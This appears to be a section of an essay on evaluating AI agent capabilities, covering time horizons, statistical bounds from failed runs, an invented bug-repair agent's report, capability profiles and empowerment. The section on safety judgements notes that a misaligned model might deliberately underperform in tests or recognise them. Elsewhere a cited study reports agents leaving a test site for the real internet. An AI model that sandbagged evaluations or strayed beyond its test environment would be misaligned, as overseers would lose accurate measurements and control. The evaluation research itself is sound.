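Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 per cent success but a shorter one at 80 per cent, although the intervals at 80 per cent overlap too much to be sure of that order. The example still shows that the required success rate may determine which of two models can do the longer task, as with Jaster's threshold for human abilities.

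Requiring a higher success rate would shorten the horizons much further. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, for which the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds, but the data cannot support extending the curve that far. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

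The 50 per cent horizons are uncertain as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would need for them. METR itself calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its version 1.1 tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

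The same proportional increase in time horizon may reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

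A horizon also covers only tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from converting scores into horizons. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggests a gap between benchmark results and real work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of benchmark performance, met the standard it sets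 for employees.

### One success and no successes

A single success is good evidence that an agent can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, provided the success was not due to luck, a leaked answer or cheating. METR's evaluators search the runs for signs of cheating and correct the scores where they find it. A long program that works, like the tightrope walk in Kenny's example, is unlikely to be a fluke.

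One success does not show that the agent is reliable, especially if evaluators ran it 1,000 times and show only the run that worked.

It is harder to show that an agent cannot do something than that it can, because "cannot" covers every prompt, harness, budget and amount of further training that might bring out the behaviour, and evaluators can test only some of these.

Even under a single set of conditions, failures only put an upper limit on the success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of no success in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

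| Tries, all of them failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

METR runs a model six times on each task, so a model that fails all six runs may still have a success rate of more than a third on that task. After 300 failures, a rate above 1 per cent is hard to believe, but a rate of 0.5 per cent would produce 300 straight failures more than a fifth of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 users each tried once, they would succeed about 50 times in total.

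The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If one unusual prompt makes the model succeed every time, and evaluators never use that prompt, they will see 300 failures and calculate the same 1 per cent bound. More tries with the prompt they did use would lower the bound but would not reveal that the model can succeed.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit on the capabilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR concluded that the tasks could not provide a limit. Drawing also on trends among earlier models and information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. The qualifier "fully and reliably" makes this claim easier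 to defend, since a model that cannot do something reliably may still do it sometimes.

METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. METR again used more than test results, including a questionnaire that Anthropic had filled in and an interview with a researcher.

### When a safety judgement rests on "cannot"

Much can depend on a claim that an AI agent cannot do something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, considers whether the company's own models might cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to carry out harmful plans unnoticed.

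Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for the review.

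If the models are judged safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, evidence that they are more capable than they seemed would remove most of the support for that judgement. The doubts about alignment also make the claim of inability less certain, because a misaligned model might deliberately do badly in tests. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Relevant capabilities may also change suddenly as models grow, so a claim that the July models cannot do something would not carry over to their successors.

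The difficulty remains even when reviewers have wider access. In November, METR reviewed the same report's section on AI systems automating research, this time with extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

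## Whether capability evaluations should be stated in modal form

A claim such as "the model cannot automate research" leaves open which tools the model has, how long it may work and how often it would have to succeed. Evaluators could instead report each result as a complete ability claim, naming the system, its tools, the information it receives, its budget, the class of situations, the other agents involved, the required result and the reliability.

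A capability evaluation stated in modal form would put its quantifiers, words such as "some" and "every", in the right order. Suppose an agent repairs half of a set of bugs with one prompt and the other half with another. Each bug has a prompt that works, but no single prompt works for all of them. An evaluator who picks the better prompt for each bug after seeing the results will report 100 per cent, while a user who has to choose one prompt in advance will get 50 per cent. Similarly, some code will open a safe whatever its combination is, but a person who doesn't know the combination has no single code that is sure to work.

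### A report on a repair agent

Mender is an invented agent that repairs bugs in software. Its evaluators run it five times on each of 300 bugs, and 1,200 of the 1,500 runs succeed. A leaderboard would show this as "Mender: 80%". A full report would start with the conditions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Mender 2.1, with a named model, a named harness and one fixed prompt, which the evaluators chose using other bugs |
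| Tools | a terminal, an editor and the project's own tests, but no internet access |
| Information | the source code and the bug report, which includes a failing test for 240 bugs and only a user's description for 60 |
| Budget | 30 minutes and 2 million tokens per run |
| Situations | random samples of both kinds of bug from 40 Python projects, January to June 2026 |
| Other agents | none: nobody answers questions or edits the code during a run |
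| Required result | hidden tests for the bug pass, and no test that used to pass now fails |
| Reliability | success in all five runs on the same bug |
| Not tested | other languages, other prompts, longer runs, bugs that span several projects |

The results follow:

| | Bugs with a failing test | Bugs with only a description | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired in at least one run | 228 of 240 (95%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |
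| Successful runs | 1,080 of 1,200 (90%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1,200 of 1,500 (80%) |
| Repaired in all five runs | 204 of 240 (85%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 216 of 300 (72%) |

The main claim then becomes "Under these conditions, Mender repairs about 85 per cent of bugs with a failing test in five runs out of five (95% confidence interval 80 to 89), and about 20 per cent of bugs with only a description (12 to 32)."

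Mender's overall score of 80 per cent could mislead a company that learns of its bugs from customer complaints. Such bugs resemble those in the test that came with only a description, for which 40 per cent of runs succeeded. The overall score is 80 per cent only because the test contained four times as many bugs of the easier kind. With equal numbers, it would have been 65 per cent.

The report's score does not show that Mender cannot repair the remaining fifth of the bugs. Mender failed all five runs on only 36 of the 300 bugs, or 12 per cent. It may be able to repair even those, since five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent, and the evaluators did not try longer runs or other prompts.

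### What the longer form adds

The results table separates three claims that a single score combines. The first row shows which bugs Mender might repair, and the last shows which it repairs reliably. Whether Mender "can" repair a bug that it fixed in three runs out of five depends on how much reliability a user needs and on whether anyone can recognise a good repair. Mender can't see the hidden tests, so it can't retry until it passes them.

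Published evaluations often leave out the conditions under which the model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than specific models. Of the full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent disclose whether the model had its reasoning mode on. In their hypothetical example, researchers test a small, older model without reasoning, tools or web search, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist.

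There is also reason to name the whole system and not just the model, because a better harness may change Mender's abilities even if the model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that governance focused on models becomes less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the base model.

Several existing templates ask for much of this information. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) asks evaluators to document the scope of a test, so that readers know which claims it supports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how uncertainty about the setup could affect scores and rankings. Carro and colleagues' framework has fields for the system's version, tools and budget. But two evaluators could fill in the same template with the same list of prompts, even though one means that some prompt on the list works and the other means that every prompt does. Stating the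 quantifiers removes this ambiguity.

Inability claims also become easier to check. "Mender cannot repair bugs that span several projects" is hard to test, because a critic can always suggest another prompt or a longer run. Other evaluators can try to refute the more specific claim that "with any of these 20 prompts and 30 minutes, Mender repairs fewer than 10 per cent of such bugs".

In some artificial environments, evaluators can prove that a task has no solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested language models on 50 planning tasks in ordinary English, ten of which had no solution. A formal model of each task, hidden from the agents, determined whether each action was possible, whether the agent had reached the goal and whether any plan existed. An evaluator could therefore distinguish an agent that missed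 an existing plan from one that had no plan to find.

The best configuration solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40 per cent. Yet acting step by step is never harder if the budget is large enough, because an agent can first write a complete plan and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes from the agents, not the environment. The agents also recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. The models included the now old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the method matters more than these rates. The method needs a complete formal model of the environment, which evaluators rarely have for real software.

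### Four objections

Evaluators can sample at random from a defined class of situations instead of listing every situation an agent will meet, which nobody can do. Mender's results on the 300 bugs are evidence about all the bugs of those two kinds in the 40 projects, including the untested ones. Applying the results to next year's bugs also requires assuming that they will be similar. Random samples tend to miss rare cases. If one bug in 1,000 makes Mender delete a database, a sample of 240 bugs has a 79 per cent chance of containing no such bug. An attacker can look for rare cases on purpose, so evaluators who worry about attacks have to search for those cases too.

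A second objection is that guarantees are out of reach for systems that act partly by chance. Mender's model chooses its words at random from a distribution, so Mender can guarantee almost nothing in Brown's sense. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for language agents, accordingly notes that random behaviour calls for probabilistic guarantees. Logicians have a notation for these:

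- ⟨C⟩^(≥*d*) φ is true if the group *C* has a strategy that brings about φ with probability at least *d*, whatever the other agents do.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this operator for strategies that depend only on what the agents observe. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a limit *k* on the number of steps, which is a formal counterpart of a stated budget.

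The operator requires only that a good strategy exists, so it doesn't quite express what an evaluation measures. An evaluation measures the strategy the agent actually follows, against whichever other agents are present. Mender's successes are good evidence that a strategy exists, since Mender followed one and nobody else was acting, but its failures are much weaker evidence that none exists. Yet a safety claim may depend on there being none. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* has a second operator for the claim that no strategy of *C* can prevent φ with a given probability. If φ is "the company's data stay intact" and the probability is at least 0.01, the claim is that nothing Mender could do would give it at least a 1 per cent chance of damaging the data, which no number of harmless test runs can prove.

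The third objection concerns the word "action". In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), a language agent's actions are a subset of the texts it can write, so a table of Mender's actions would need a row for every such text. This doesn't affect claims that Mender can do something, because each needs only one row, which the evaluators have seen Mender use. An inability claim has to cover every row, but evaluators can sometimes group the rows by their effects. If Mender's account has no permission to change the main copy of the code, then nothing Mender writes will change that copy, provided the permissions work and nobody else carries out what it writes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes formal models of this kind, in which a state records the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, and a proposition might be that the agent has logged in or exceeded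 its budget.

Finally, the form may make weak evidence look precise. The confidence intervals in Mender's report account only for chance in the selection of bugs. They would be just as narrow if the hidden tests accepted bad repairs, or if Mender's model had seen the correct repairs in training. The same risk arises in *Frontier Lag*, where Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the combined effect of restrictions on a test by multiplying estimates of the performance that remains after each one. They arrive at about 12 per cent of what the best systems can do. They warn that the restrictions interact and that four of the estimates also involve a change of model, but readers are more likely to remember the 12 per cent than the warnings.

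Evaluators can reduce this danger by printing the counts next to the claim and writing "not tested" where it applies. If they have only a few runs, they should give the counts and make no general claim.

On balance, evaluators should state a result in modal form when an important decision depends on it. They can use ordinary sentences, since the symbols add little outside a formal model. The form is most useful for positive claims about a class that someone has sampled, and for inability claims that follow from an agent's permissions. It can't supply the missing evidence for a broad claim such as "cannot automate research", but a long entry under "not tested" would show readers that the evidence is missing.

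### Capability profiles and agentic profiles

A report like Mender's covers only tasks like those in the test, but employers often want to know about other tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to predict performance from a profile of underlying capabilities. They compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that the jumper has cleared 85 per cent of all bars so far.

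The profiles rely on two language models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, of how much each of about 19,500 test questions demands of capabilities such as language, memory and planning. A statistical model then infers a system's level on eight dimensions from which questions the system answers correctly. For each dimension that a question requires, it subtracts the demand from the system's level, and it gives extra weight to shortfalls when it combines the results. Suppose a question requires two dimensions, and the system is one unit above the demand on the first and one unit below on the second. With the model's baseline set to zero, the predicted chance of success is 39 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent it would be if the two differences cancelled out.

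Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents with known profiles and recovered their relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated answers were generated by the same statistical model that the method uses, so this doesn't show that the model fits real systems. They also profiled six real systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six had similar profiles, generally strong on factual knowledge and language but weak on reasoning about objects.

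To apply the profiles to jobs, they asked 410 employees which capabilities matter most for their work. A capability can be important to a task even if the task requires only a low level of it. Answering routine letters, for example, may depend mostly on language, but simple language is enough. The scores therefore rank systems by how well they suit a task, but do not give a probability of success. The profiles also describe models without tools, so they would not describe Mender. They could still help Mender's evaluators decide what to test next, such as bugs that require a lot of planning.

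Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a different kind of profile to help regulators match oversight to risk. It rates an agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with little control over physical objects gets the same efficacy rating, 3 out of 5, as one that has moderate control but can affect the world only through people.

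An agentic profile can change greatly when the same model gets new tools or a new environment. Mender, for example, needs less oversight if it only suggests repairs than if it installs them itself. But a user can't learn from the profile which bugs Mender can repair or how reliably. The categories also have gaps. If Mender could directly change a live payment system, its environment wouldn't be simulated, physical, or one in which people carry out its suggestions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as initial guidance that needs refinement.

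### Empowerment

Evaluators have to choose which results to test for and may overlook an important one. Empowerment, a measure that needs no list of goals, is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different later states the agent can produce. For example, an agent that can only switch a lamp on or off, once, has an empowerment of 1 bit.

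*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an agent can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any goal. In its example, a person has three steps and one of four possible goals. A robot can unlock either the goals or a board of seven unrelated switches, and only what it unlocks responds to the person's actions.

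| What responds to the person | Possible futures | Empowerment | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven irrelevant switches | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 |
| The four goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person has eight options at each step, since they can flip one of the seven or do nothing. With the goals, they can reach one of four at one of three steps, or reach none. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and leave the person unable to reach any goal.

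The last column of the table resembles the conditional analysis of ability because it gives the probability that the person would reach a goal if they pursued it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high probabilities for many separate goals guarantee a certain amount of empowerment. The example shows that the converse is false.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures a related quantity from records of what agents do, using the choices an agent actually makes rather than those that would give it the most influence. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, even if that action is the best one, so the method needs runs in which the agent's behaviour varies, for example because its goals do. It must also match different descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at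 x=1, y=2".

On three of the four websites in one benchmark, agents with higher empowerment tended to do better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no relationship, possibly because the difficult part was reasoning about prices. On a copy of Reddit, one model had fairly high empowerment but performed badly. In 40 per cent of its runs, it had left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many irrelevant pages. In a customer-service test that the agents almost always failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. These models are now old, but newer agents could also behave in varied and useless ways.

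Empowerment may be more useful for detecting when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues made agents find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use an administrator's account. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when an agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, so the second figure reflects an error in the estimate. When an evaluator sees such a jump, they could test which particular results the agent can now bring about.

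### Updating an ability claim

Mender's report describes one version in one test, but users will go on to see successes and failures of their own. The logic of deemed ability that Troquard developed gives rules for taking these into account:

- A confirmation makes the agent deemed able to bring about φ, and a disconfirmation makes it not deemed able.
- Either status lasts until evidence of the opposite kind arrives.
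- Nobody is deemed able without a confirmation, now or in the past.

The person who sets up the system decides what counts as evidence. In one version, a success counts as confirmation and a failed attempt as disconfirmation. In another, missing an agreed deadline counts as disconfirmation, even if the agent might have succeeded later.

If one failure were enough to disconfirm the ability, Mender would lose its status after one unlucky run and regain it after the next success. The evaluators could instead set a threshold, such as repairing 75 per cent of bugs with a failing test in all five runs. A test would confirm the ability if the whole confidence interval lay above 75 per cent, and disconfirm it if the whole interval lay below. Mender's interval of 80 to 89 per cent confirms it. If a later test found 28 reliable repairs among 40 bugs, the interval would run from about 55 to 82 per cent,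 and Mender would keep its status because the interval includes the threshold. With 60 among 100, the interval would run from about 50 to 69 per cent, and Mender would lose its status.

Troquard's example of an online book market shows why the record should name other agents. A customer wants two copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and three sellers each offer one. The market orders from the first two, but the second has no stock and buys from the third, which has temporarily closed, so the customer gets only one copy. The second seller's ability depended on the third, and nothing in the record showed this. Mender might depend in the same way on another company's server.

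If Mender's developer replaces the model inside it, the evaluators should start a new record, because the old confirmations concern a different system. Under Troquard's rules, the new version would begin as "not deemed able" to do anything. This default is sensible for choosing a bookseller but dangerous for safety, because it gives an agent that nobody has tested for a harmful ability the same status as one that has failed every test for it. A safety record therefore needs a third status, "not tested".
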